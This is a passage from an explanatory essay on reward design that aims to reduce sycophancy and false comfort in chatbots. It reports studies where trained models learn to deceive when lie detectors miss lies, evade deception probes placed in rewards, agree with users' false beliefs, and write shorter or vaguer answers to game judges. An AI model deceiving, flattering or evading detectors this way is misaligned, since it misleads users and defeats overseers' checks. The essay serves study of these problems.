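Suppose Colin asks his question without pasting in the vet's report, and the chatbot answers, "Two days made no difference." A judge could not tell from the conversation whether that is true or whether an operation would have saved the dog. But the judge could still recognise that the chatbot has no grounds for the claim, which is enough to make the answer false comfort.

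A probe has the same problem, because the chatbot's activations contain no information about the dog beyond what Colin typed. A probe might, however, detect that the chatbot lacks an answer. *Honesty Is a Race* describes evidence that probes can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones even after fine-tuning has damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know".

Even when the report is in the conversation, a probe for lies does not measure truth. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained theirs to find statements that the model believes are false. Suppose the chatbot misreads Ruth's report and concludes that an earlier visit would have saved her dog, but tells her that the delay made no difference. A perfect probe would flag this true reply as a lie. The researchers also excluded misleading statements that are literally true, so their probe might not flag "It wasn't your fault"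 in Colin's case.

### Lies that differ from the training examples

Probes work best on the kind of lie they were trained on. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models given prompts that led them to lie about trivia. The detectors were a judge that read the model's written reasoning, two probes, and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. All four tended to work better on more capable models.

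The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They kept only conversations in which the model's reasoning showed that it held the belief it was denying. On these lies, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the other. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.) The classifier's fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The judge scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning it read.

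von Klinski and colleagues, whose tests showed that some probes detect instruction-following instead of truth, also checked for two other confusions. One was with how likely the model was to produce a statement, and the other was with what the character it was playing believed. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. Confusion with likelihood would be especially awkward in training. As a model came to give false comfort more readily, such a probe could start to rate that comfort as more truthful.

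### A sycophancy penalty from a probe

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, took an early step from penalising phrases to penalising activations. They trained a probe inside a reward model to distinguish sycophantic replies from others, then replaced the reward R with

R̂ = R − λ · S

where S is the probe's sycophancy score. This has the same form as a phrase penalty, except that S is negative for replies that the probe classes as non-sycophantic, so those replies gain points. The researchers chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the ordinary reward did.

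They tested the new reward on feedback about 300 poems. For each poem, the user gave no opinion, said "I really like the poem", or said "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether stating an opinion had made the feedback more positive. If the feedback became more positive for 80 per cent of poems when the user liked them and for 20 per cent when the user disliked them, the "positivity gap" would be 60 points. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap of about zero.

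A language model wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback for each request, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the gap widened under the ordinary reward and narrowed under the modified one. However, the test measures deference rather than accuracy, because a model that praised every poem equally would have no gap, however bad the poems were. The researchers also only selected among a fixed model's replies and did not train a model on the new reward. Training might have led the model to find replies that scored well on the probe without being any less sycophantic.

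### Using a lie detector to label training data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models with the help of a detector. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive reply denies it.

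The researchers used 5 per cent of the examples to train a probe as a lie detector, which they then used only to label the rest for preference training. The set-up simulates cheap labellers who like lies they don't notice, and experts who review whatever the detector flags. The researchers assigned 1 point to a truthful reply, 2 points to an undetected lie and −1 point to a detected lie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time and a detected lie about 12 per cent of the time.

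Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels in two ways. With Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group-based method described earlier, the model writes its own replies during training and a reward model scores them. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the model learns only from the fixed pairs of replies.

Under GRPO, how often the trained model deceived depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate. The model deceived in 8 per cent of its replies when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, and in 93 per cent when the detector caught 57 per cent. Deception rose abruptly, passing 85 per cent once the true positive rate fell below about 75 per cent. Under DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25 per cent at realistic true positive rates. With a detector that caught 82 per cent of lies, the model deceived in 15 per cent of its replies.

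### Why detection rate, exploration and the KL term matter

The labels alone would not predict this much deception. If the detector catches 70 per cent of lies, the truthful reply wins about 70 per cent of the comparisons. A model that lied at random would average 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 points, while an honest model would get 1 point every time.

But GRPO samples several replies to each prompt, so training can find lies that reliably earn 2 points and favour them over the truth, even though most lies lose points. DPO uses only one fixed pair per prompt, which gives the model far less opportunity to discover such lies. The DPO model's rate of deception stayed much closer to the rate at which lies won in the labels.

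A high detection rate leaves fewer undetected lies for the model to exploit and for the reward model to learn from. At about 90 per cent detection, Cundy and Gleave's reward model seems not to have learned the labellers' preference for the few lies that went undetected. That protection may weaken as reward models improve. GRPO generally produced more deception at the same detection rate when the researchers used a stronger reward model, trained on the exact points.

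The KL term limits how far training can move the model towards rewarded lies, because a higher β reduces the effect of each extra point of reward on a reply's odds. When Cundy and Gleave used a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, deception fell towards zero as they raised β. When β was below 0.05, about 90 per cent of replies were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent, β mattered much less. The KL term helps only if the starting model is honest, because it keeps the trained model's behaviour close to the starting model's.

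These results are discouraging for word lists. The invented list in Colin's example caught 60 per cent of dishonest replies and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of honest ones. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68 per cent and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent, but it was still not accurate enough for GRPO unless the KL term was strong. The comparison is loose because a phrase penalty enters the reward directly, and real raters may not prefer lies as consistently as the simulated labellers did.

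Developers also have to measure the detection rate correctly. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold for a widely used earlier probe. Correcting it reduced the probe's reported detection rate, at 1 per cent false alarms, from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a difference of that size separated mostly honest models from mostly deceptive ones.

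Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90 per cent on the relevant kind of text, a low-exploration method such as DPO, strong regularisation towards a trusted honest model, and a monitor that plays no part in the labelling. Their findings cover only one dataset, and they counted a reply as deceptive only if the conversation directly contradicted it. By that definition, telling Colin that two days made no difference would be deceptive if he had supplied a vet's report showing otherwise, but not if he had supplied no report.

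### Larger models and unfamiliar replies

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies, the share of replies containing undetected deception fell from 34 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent for the largest. The larger models' reward models learned the labellers' preference for undetected lies more accurately, but the larger models also started out less deceptive, and this had the greater effect.

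False alarms became a serious problem on unfamiliar text. When set to catch nearly all lies, a detector trained on other models' replies flagged more than half of the truthful replies from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. With Qwen models, a detector trained on a different dataset flagged over 30 per cent of truthful replies while catching 90 per cent of lies.

The researchers also tried a simpler procedure with no expert review, in which every flagged reply got −1 point whether or not it was truthful. Deception stayed about as low as before, even when the detector flagged roughly half of the eight-billion-parameter model's truthful replies. This fits the earlier condition on penalties, because the detector still flagged a far larger share of lies than of truthful replies. But the researchers did not examine how the training affected the models' other abilities, so their results can't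 show whether someone like Ruth would lose true consolation.

A better detector did not prevent verbal habits either. The smallest Qwen model came to open nearly all of its replies with "Unfortunately", including many truthful ones.

### Probes as the reward itself

Both of these experiments kept the lie detector out of the reward, where using one is riskier. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Hollinsworth and colleagues in *Scaling Trends*, found that models could learn to evade deception probes in the reward, although a strong enough KL term or a suitable penalty weight prevented this.

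Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for correcting its factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, first checked the claims in long answers by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, and graded Gemma's attempts to retract or correct mistakes. The researchers trained probes to predict those verdicts from Gemma's activations. When Gemma was then trained, it received a higher reward for a retraction or correction that the probes rated as sound, provided that it was also readable and on topic. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not raise its score by changing how it represented its text.

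The full system reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Gemma's own improvement accounted for 10 percentage points of that. The rest came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, with 13 points from the mistakes corrected and 35 from greater accuracy in the rest of the answer. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not improved simply by making fewer claims.

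Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064. They list applying the method to sycophancy as future work. Web search works well for checking claims about history or biology, but it would not help a grader find out what was wrong with Colin's dog.

### Penalties that a language model writes during training

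Prasad and colleagues knew from the start which fault they wanted to reduce. Baldo and colleagues wanted to catch faults that nobody had anticipated, so their method, Dynalize, has a language model read training samples and write the penalties.

Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward scores and a label showing whether each reply scored above or below its group's average. Its instructions ask for flaws that the reward model seems to favour, described precisely enough for a judge to recognise in a single reply. A new penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts and must not overlap with an existing one. A smaller language model then checks every training reply against the current penalties. The reward is

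r_t(x,y) = r_RM(x,y) − λ · Σ_j h_j(x,y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, the sum covers all penalties in force at step t, and h_j is 1 if the judge finds flaw j in the reply and 0 if it doesn't. With λ at 0.5, a reply with two flaws loses a point. The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled replies triggers it any longer.

The formula is like the one for a phrase penalty, except that h_j depends on the prompt x as well as the reply y. A judge could therefore apply a penalty such as "tells the owner that the delay made no difference when the vet's report shows that it did" to Colin's reply but not to Ruth's.

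In the main experiment, Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model for 200 steps, once with the reward model alone and once with Dynalize. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The researchers measured quality independently with MindEval, a benchmark in which the model holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients and a language model rates it from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

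With the reward model alone, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps, while the reward model's own score kept rising. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 at the end. GLM 5.2 had both written the penalties and rated the conversations, so two other models rated the same conversations as a check. Dynalize scored higher by 0.46 points with one and 0.64 with the other. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

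About half of the gain came from the criterion for natural, unrepetitive communication. It had been the weakest component of the 3.39 score, and it rose from 2.52 to 3.66. The score for clinical accuracy and competence rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. Without penalties, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covering that opening took effect.

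One published example shows the difference in style. A patient says irritation "kinda took over". The model trained without penalties gives a long reply that begins with "Okay", lists what the patient noticed and offers several techniques. The model trained with Dynalize responds with a question about what it looked like when the irritation took over.

### What the penalties covered

GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties in the counselling run. Some concerned wording or punctuation, others the structure of a reply, and others its substance.

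| Penalty | What the judge looked for | Step added | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational filler | Openings such as "Nice." or "Okay, so" | 47 | Persisted at a low rate |
| Em-dash inflation | Asides between dashes in nearly every clause | 152 | Vanished within a few steps |
| Stacked questions | Two or more questions in one reply | 37 | Persisted at a low rate |
| Pre-emptive insight | Telling patients what they have realised before they agree | 5 | Persisted at a low rate |
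| Reassurance about burden | Unprompted assurances that an exercise won't be much work | 167 | Vanished within a few steps |
| Reassurance about low stakes | Repeated assurances that patients needn't do an exercise perfectly | 182 | Vanished within a few steps |

Only rare behaviours vanished, and those that persisted were among the most common. Over 90 per cent of replies from the model trained without penalties had at least one of the 20 flaws, with more than four per reply on average. The model trained with Dynalize averaged fewer than two per reply.

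None of the 20 penalties depends on whether a statement is true. The two on reassurance target padding and defensiveness, though a counsellor who tells a patient that an exercise needn't be perfect may well be right. A second experiment, in which the model trained on longer conversations with a simulated patient, produced penalties that come closer to targeting sycophancy. One covers calling a patient's idea "clever" or "perfect" when the praise feels patronising or unearned. The judge assesses how the praise comes across but isn't instructed to check whether the idea is good.

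MindEval doesn't measure honesty directly either. A counsellor who gave a patient false comfort might lose points for clinical accuracy, but no criterion compares each claim with the facts of the case. The gain from 3.39 to 3.84 shows that the penalties preserved the quality of the counselling, as rated by language models. Whether the model also gave less false comfort remains untested.

Using Dynalize for that purpose would present two problems. First, GLM 5.2 has to detect a flaw before it can write a penalty for it. If 1 per cent of replies contain false comfort, a sample of 32 has only about a 4 per cent chance of including it for two different prompts. Second, every penalty deducts the same half point, so a reply would lose no more for telling Colin that his delay made no difference than for opening with "Okay".

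Baldo and colleagues also tried fixing the reward model instead. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies that illustrated the flaws to the original 30,000 or so, trained a new reward model, and used it without penalties. The counselling score again rose and then fell. When they ran Dynalize with the new reward model, they found mostly different flaws. A fixed list of penalties would presumably have gone out of date in the same way, even if a capable model had written it in full sentences.

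### Cost, transparency and error

No study has compared all of these detectors on the same replies. The error figures below come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the detectors.

| Option | Cost | What people can inspect | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | A string search, which costs almost nothing | Every entry and every match | Three dictionaries put 54 to 64% of financial sentences in the right class |
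| Text classifier | Labelled examples, then a small model run on each reply | Examples and scores, but seldom the reason for a score | AUROC of 0.61 to 0.70 for sycophancy when Jiang and colleagues gave it only the reply |
| Activation probe | Labelled examples and access to the model's activations, then little per reply | Weights and scores, but not directly what they stand for | Balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 to 0.65 on trained ones |
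| Judge with a fixed question | A language model run on each reply, and far more with web search | The question and the verdict, in plain language | Balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies visible in the model's reasoning |
| Judge with evolving penalties | A language model run on each reply, plus a larger one every few steps | Each penalty, in plain language, and when it applied | No error rate for honesty; 3.84 against 3.39 on counselling quality |

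The plain-language penalties keep much of the transparency that makes word lists attractive. A developer can read a penalty and remove it before it does harm. In the experiment with longer conversations, GLM 5.2 wrote a penalty on reassuring openings that gave "Thanks for being honest about that" as an example. A clinician might reasonably want to keep that sentence for a patient who has just admitted something difficult. If a probe had the same bias, the developer couldn't read it directly and would have to discover it from the probe's errors.

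Prasad and colleagues suggest using a probe for most replies and a more accurate checker, which needs more compute, when the probe's score is uncertain. In Ruth and Colin's cases, the checker would be worth using only if it received the vet's reports.

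## Rewards that check the claim against the facts

Classifiers, probes and judges can all look for signs that a reply is dishonest. A developer can instead compare what the reply claims with a record of the facts, and leave the model free to word the claim as it likes. The reward is then

r'(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ·e(y,z)

where z is the record and e(y,z) is the number of claims in the reply that the record contradicts. If z is the vet's report, "Nothing you did could have changed this" costs nothing when the model says it to Ruth, for whom it is true, and λ when the model says it to Colin, for whom it is false.

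In the example of four kinds of reply to Colin, 20 per cent were dishonest, and a phrase penalty with a factor of 0.1 cut that to 13.6 per cent. If the same factor applied to every dishonest reply and no honest ones, the share would fall to 2.4 per cent. A checker that caught 87 per cent of dishonest replies and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of honest ones would still cut it to 5.8 per cent.

### How training amplifies agreement

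Shapira and colleagues worked out the mathematics of such a correction for one kind of dishonesty, agreeing with a user's false belief. They start by analysing how training makes that agreement more common.

Suppose a user says something false, and each of the starting model's replies either agrees with the user or corrects them. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies and m₀ the average over the correcting ones, where r is the reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so agreement becomes more likely whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

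The difference can come from the raters. Suppose they prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model learns to score agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. If 20 per cent of the starting model's replies agree with the false belief, training with β at 0.5 raises that to 36 per cent. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 94 per cent.

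Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may have such a preference because they like replies that feel supportive or because they share the user's misconception. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions.

The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement higher than correction. They took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, considering more candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. A penalty is therefore needed only on the prompts where agreement scored higher, because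 the reward models already scored correction higher on the others.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues looked for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. Of all such policies, they wanted the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They proved that there is exactly one, and that a developer can reach it by training on

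r'(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ(x)·A(x,y)·F(x)

where A(x,y) is 1 if the reply endorses the user's view and 0 otherwise, and F(x) is 1 if that view is false and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

λ(x) = max{0, β·log(m₁/m₀)}

If training would not increase agreement, the penalty is zero. If every agreeing reply scores 0.41 points more than every correcting one, λ is 0.41, which brings agreement back from 36 to 20 per cent. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of two correcting replies, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about correcting people well. A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of compute and might not carry over to new prompts, so the researchers also derive a version with a single λ that holds agreement at its starting level on average.

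A keyword penalty on agreement penalises "you're absolutely right" whether or not the user is right, and misses a reply that accepts a false belief in other words. A penalty that checks the user's claim against the facts penalises agreement in either wording, but only when the belief is false.

The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that every reply either agrees with the user or doesn't. In practice, the developer also needs to know which users are mistaken and to have a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that views are often implicit, and that a model trained against a detector may exploit its errors. They have not tested the correction in training. Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty is similar, but they used it only to choose among a fixed model's replies.

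Even a perfect version would leave the model agreeing with false beliefs as often as it did at the start, which is 20 per cent of the time in the example. It also wouldn't help Colin, because he is right about the delay, so F is 0. Helping him would require checking the reply's own claim.

### Removing agreement without checking who is right

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, show what can happen when a correction ignores whether the user is right. They gave five reward models multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested an answer. In each model's activations, they found the direction p that best separated agreeing with the suggestion from disagreeing, by subtracting the average activations for one from those for the other. They then replaced the activations h with

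h − (p·h)·p

which removes the part of h that lies along p, and computed the scores from what was left. The table averages the results over the five models and four sets of questions.

| How often the reward model favoured the user's suggestion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion, on questions the model got right unaided | 44% | 38% |
| Right suggestion, on questions the model got wrong unaided | 51% | 27% |

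Fein and colleagues removed a signal of agreement in general from reward models, which still favoured more than a third of the wrong suggestions. Helpful agreement fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while wrongful agreement fell in 17 and rose in three. The worst result came from a reward model by the research institute AllenAI on school mathematics, where helpful agreement dropped from 96 to 28 per cent and wrongful agreement rose from 76 to 89 per cent. The experiment does not show that penalising wrongful agreement makes a model disagree with everything, because Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot or penalise wrongful agreement.

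The same method worked much better on hedging. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to prefer it to a wrong answer. Removing the direction for hedging almost eliminated that penalty. Hedging can be identified from the answer alone, but judging whether agreement is a fault also requires knowing whether the user is right.

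### Testing whether answers follow evidence or pressure

A reward can also check whether a model's answer changes for good reasons. Mohsin and colleagues, whose reward includes the hedge detector described earlier, built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, and matters of opinion such as politics. Each group has one question and two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. The model first answers from each passage without pressure. The researchers kept a group only if a language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, found that the two answers contradicted each other.

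In each prompt, a user asserts one of the answers, speaking as a student, an expert or a Nobel laureate. Three levels of pressure and two passages give six prompts per group. The evidence contradicts the user in half of them. The reward has a separate term for each fault.

| Fault | What the reward measures |
|---|---|
| Giving in to pressure | Whether the reply contradicts the model's pressure-free answer from the same evidence |
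| Ignoring the evidence | Whether the pressure-free answer implies the reply |
| Staying neutral when the evidence opposes the user | How far the reply takes the side that the evidence supports |
| Vague or automatic agreement | Hedging words, and whether the reply implies the user's opinion |
| Factual error, in mathematics and physics only | Whether the reply matches an answer that can be verified |

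In one example, the user favoured a universal basic income but the evidence was against it. Before training, a model told a user presented as a Nobel laureate "you are absolutely right", but told one presented as an economist that the evidence was mixed. A phrase list might catch only the first reply. This reward gives both replies a low score, because the model had used the same evidence to argue against the policy when it was not under pressure.

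Removing the reward's pressure term raised the measured shift between answers under low and high pressure from 0.031 to 0.155, while removing any other term left it below 0.05. This suggests the terms have separate effects. But the same inference model supplies both the reward and the measure, so SycophancyEval, a different test whose wordings were absent from training, gives better evidence. When users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the trained models were less sycophantic than before training. The rate fell by 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models, for example from 71.5 to 55.0 per cent in Llama 3.1. The training had therefore taught more than a response to particular phrases, although every model remained sycophantic more than half the time.

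The training prompts applied pressure only through claims of authority. Training brought no improvement on matters of opinion when users instead mentioned how much they had invested in an opinion. Colin's pressure is emotional too. A developer could train against this kind of pressure by writing prompts in which an owner begs to hear that the delay made no difference, and pairing each prompt with two vet's reports with opposite findings.

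On matters of opinion, the reward compares the model's answer under pressure with the answer it gives without pressure. The method therefore needs no answer key, but if the model misreads the evidence without pressure, the reward trains it to repeat the mistake under pressure.

### Rewarding an honest probability

When a model can only estimate the answer, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages it to guess, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know".

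A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what turns out to be true. It is proper if a speaker can expect the best score by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which charges a loss of

(q − o)²

where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model believes a claim is 70 per cent likely to be true.

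- If it says 70 per cent, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21.
- If it says 100 per cent, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1², or 0.30.
- If it says 50 per cent, its loss is 0.25 whatever happens.

In general, if the model believes a claim with probability p and states probability q, its expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model's answer doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Exaggerating confidence and feigning doubt therefore both increase the expected loss.

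*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues at MIT, describes a way to train on this rule. After reasoning about a question, the model gives an answer and a numerical confidence, and its reward is

o − (q − o)²

where o is now 1 if the answer is correct. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. A model that states its real confidence p earns p² on average, or 0.49 when p is 0.7 and 0.04 when p is 0.2. It therefore still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero has no loss at all.

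*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic score, which is also proper, has no limit on its losses and can give a deliberate error a higher reward than an honest answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the logarithmic loss, and a model's best answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50 per cent confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. Giving an answer the model knows is wrong, with zero confidence, earns 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 0.

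Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models' stated confidence less reliable, while their reward made it more reliable and improved accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Preference-based rewards are a poor substitute. Fein and colleagues tested whether their five reward models favoured a high-confidence label on questions the models could answer correctly. The highest correlation was only 0.35 before any correction.

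This training scores a number, so nobody has to decide what "probably" means, which varied between sets of questions in earlier tests. But a chatbot can state reliable confidence without helping Ruth or Colin. Suppose the delay made no difference for 70 of every 100 owners who ask about one, as in Ruth's case. A chatbot that tells everyone there is a 70 per cent chance that the delay made no difference is perfectly calibrated, with an average loss of 0.21. If it used the vet's reports to tell people like Ruth 95 per cent and people like Colin 5 per cent, its loss would fall to 0.0025. The Brier score therefore rewards a chatbot for using the reports as well as for admitting doubt.

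### A hedging penalty beside a check on each claim

A long reply contains many claims, and one score for the whole reply can hide which of them were wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) scores them separately for a model that writes detailed captions for images. A judge model compares the caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each one against the image. It then assigns every error a weight, which is 1 for a fault of style, 1.25 for a missing detail and 1.6 for a false claim. The reward is

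½ − ½ · (E − E_ref) / (1.6 · D)

where E and E_ref are the total weights of the errors in the caption and in the reference, and D is the number of differences. If the judge finds five differences, with errors weighing 2.85 in the caption and 1 in the reference, the reward is 0.38. A caption with fewer or milder errors than the reference scores above 0.5.

The system also keeps a small word-level penalty for expressions on a fixed list, such as "possibly", "might be" and "hard to tell". The caption can contain one match for every 90 words without penalty, and each further match multiplies the reward by about 0.9. The judge separately treats vagueness as an error, but only when the image clearly supports a definite claim.

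The word penalty roughly halved hedging, from 1.75 to 0.89 word-list matches per hundred words, but it hardly changed how accurate or complete the captions were. False claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. Changing the weights that the claim check gave to errors had a much larger effect. With equal weights and no hedging penalty, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. With the heaviest weights on serious errors, they averaged 1.32 and 0.92.

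A reward needs to count missing facts separately because a model can avoid false claims by saying less. When a judge gave each caption a single score without seeing a reference, the model learned to write short, cautious captions. Its average score on a captioning benchmark fell from 69.5 to 65.8, whereas the reward based on differences raised it to 71.5. In Colin's case, the reply "I'm so sorry, he was lucky to have you" contradicts nothing in the vet's report, but it doesn't answer his question.

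### The record for Ruth and Colin

A reward can distinguish the two conversations only if the record shows whether an earlier visit would have changed the outcome. A useful record would contain the diagnosis, the date symptoms began, what treatment could have achieved on that date, and how sure the vet is. The grader also needs to see the owner's question.

| Reply | Ruth's record | Colin's record |
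|---|---|---|
| "It wasn't your fault." | True | Misleading as an answer to his question |
| "Nothing you did could have changed this." | True | False |
| "An earlier visit would have made a difference." | False | True |
| "I'm so sorry. This must be very hard." | Question left unanswered | Question left unanswered |

A developer could write training cases in pairs, with the same message from the owner and reports that differ only in the fact that determines the correct answer. A model that ignored the report would give the same answer to both cases, and at least one answer would be wrong.

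The chatbot needs the record too. Suppose the grader has the vet's reports but the chatbot doesn't, and 70 per cent of owners are in Ruth's position. If a true claim earns 1 point, a false one loses 1 and an admission of ignorance earns nothing, then telling every owner that the delay made no difference earns 0.4 points on average. The model would learn to falsely reassure 30 per cent of owners. The developer could deduct more than 2.33 points for a false claim, so that guessing scores worse than admitting ignorance, or use the Brier score. The developer could also check each reply only against the information the chatbot was given, so that an unsupported reassurance counts as an error even if it happens to be true.

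### Missing facts, wrong records and misleading truths

Some comforting statements can't be checked against a record. Nobody can verify "he knew you loved him", and only later events could show whether Colin's grief eased. If the reward ignores such statements, the model can make them without grounds. If the reward treats them as errors, the model may stop offering harmless kindness. Vets also often can't say whether two days would have mattered. A developer who labels each of those cases "yes" or "no" would teach the model to sound certain when the vet was unsure.

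Records can also be wrong. If a vet mistakes a treatable blockage for an untreatable cancer, a reply telling the owner that nothing could have helped earns a higher reward, and a test that uses the same record would count it as correct. *ClaimDiff-RL* limits this risk by using the reference caption only to find points to check, then checking them against the image. A grader of Colin's conversation seldom has comparable evidence unless it can see the scans and test results behind the report. Graders make mistakes too. Three experts who reviewed about 300 of the judge's decisions on false and missing claims in captions found 87 per cent of them correct.

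A reply can mislead even if every statement in it is true. A chatbot might tell Colin that many owners wait a day or two and that vomiting usually passes by itself. Both statements could be true and consistent with the vet's report, yet together they suggest that the delay didn't matter. A grader that checks each claim separately would pass the reply. To catch the problem, the grader would have to work out what the reply would lead Colin to believe about the two days and compare that with the report.

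## Rewards drawn from what happened afterwards

Predicting what a reply will lead someone to believe is hard, but a developer can sometimes wait and see what follows. Finance researchers have made a similar change to their word lists. Loughran and McDonald had chosen words by judging what they usually mean in business. García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, used share prices to choose them instead.

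### Letting share prices choose the words

García, Hu and Rohrer used transcripts of 85,530 earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its latest results with investors and analysts. For each call, they measured how the company's shares moved relative to the market over four days around it. They then used a statistical model to estimate which of the 16,384 most common words went with higher returns and which with lower ones.

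With so many words, some will match the returns by luck. The researchers therefore fitted the model 500 times, each time to a random 5,000 calls, and gave every word the score

share of runs in which it was positive − share of runs in which it was negative

A word that came out positive in 450 runs (90 per cent) and negative in 10 (2 per cent) scores 88 per cent. Words scoring above 80 per cent went on the positive list, and words scoring below −80 per cent went on the negative list.

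As a test, they chose words from calls up to 2015 and used them to explain returns around calls from 2016 to 2020.

| Information used | Variation in returns explained |
|---|---|
| Company data, such as size and earnings surprise | 1.7% |
| Company data and words only on the older finance list | 2.1% |
| Company data and words only on the learned list | 4.6% |
| Company data and words on both lists | 5.4% |

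The second row understates how well the older list did, because it leaves out the words that both lists share, which did best. But the lists share few words. When García and colleagues repeated the selection with all the calls, they kept only 18 of the older list's 347 positive words and 30 of its 2,345 negative words, and the whole learned list has only 169 words.

Some of its entries would surprise someone choosing words by hand. The most frequent positive word is "think", while "believe" and "confident" are negative. Managers may say "we still believe" mostly when they have something to defend, but the method doesn't establish the reason. The list also did less well outside earnings calls. On the calls, an increase of one standard deviation in the learned positive words went with a return 0.98 percentage points higher. On annual reports, which move share prices less, the figure was 0.11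 points, and the learned negative words had no detectable relationship with returns.

The learned list is still a proxy, though a better one. Even together, the company data and both lists leave more than 93 per cent of the variation in returns unexplained. Share prices also reflect how investors reacted that week, which may differ from how the company later fared. A manager could also raise the score by replacing "believe" with "think", without improving the company's results.

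A developer could build a list of chatbot phrases in the same way, by finding which ones most often come before a bad outcome. Such a list would still give "It wasn't your fault" the same score for Ruth and Colin. Outcome data are more useful for scoring the reply itself.

### When the outcome is a thumbs-up

The easiest outcome for a developer to record is whether the user liked the reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed what can happen when a model is trained to get users' approval. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

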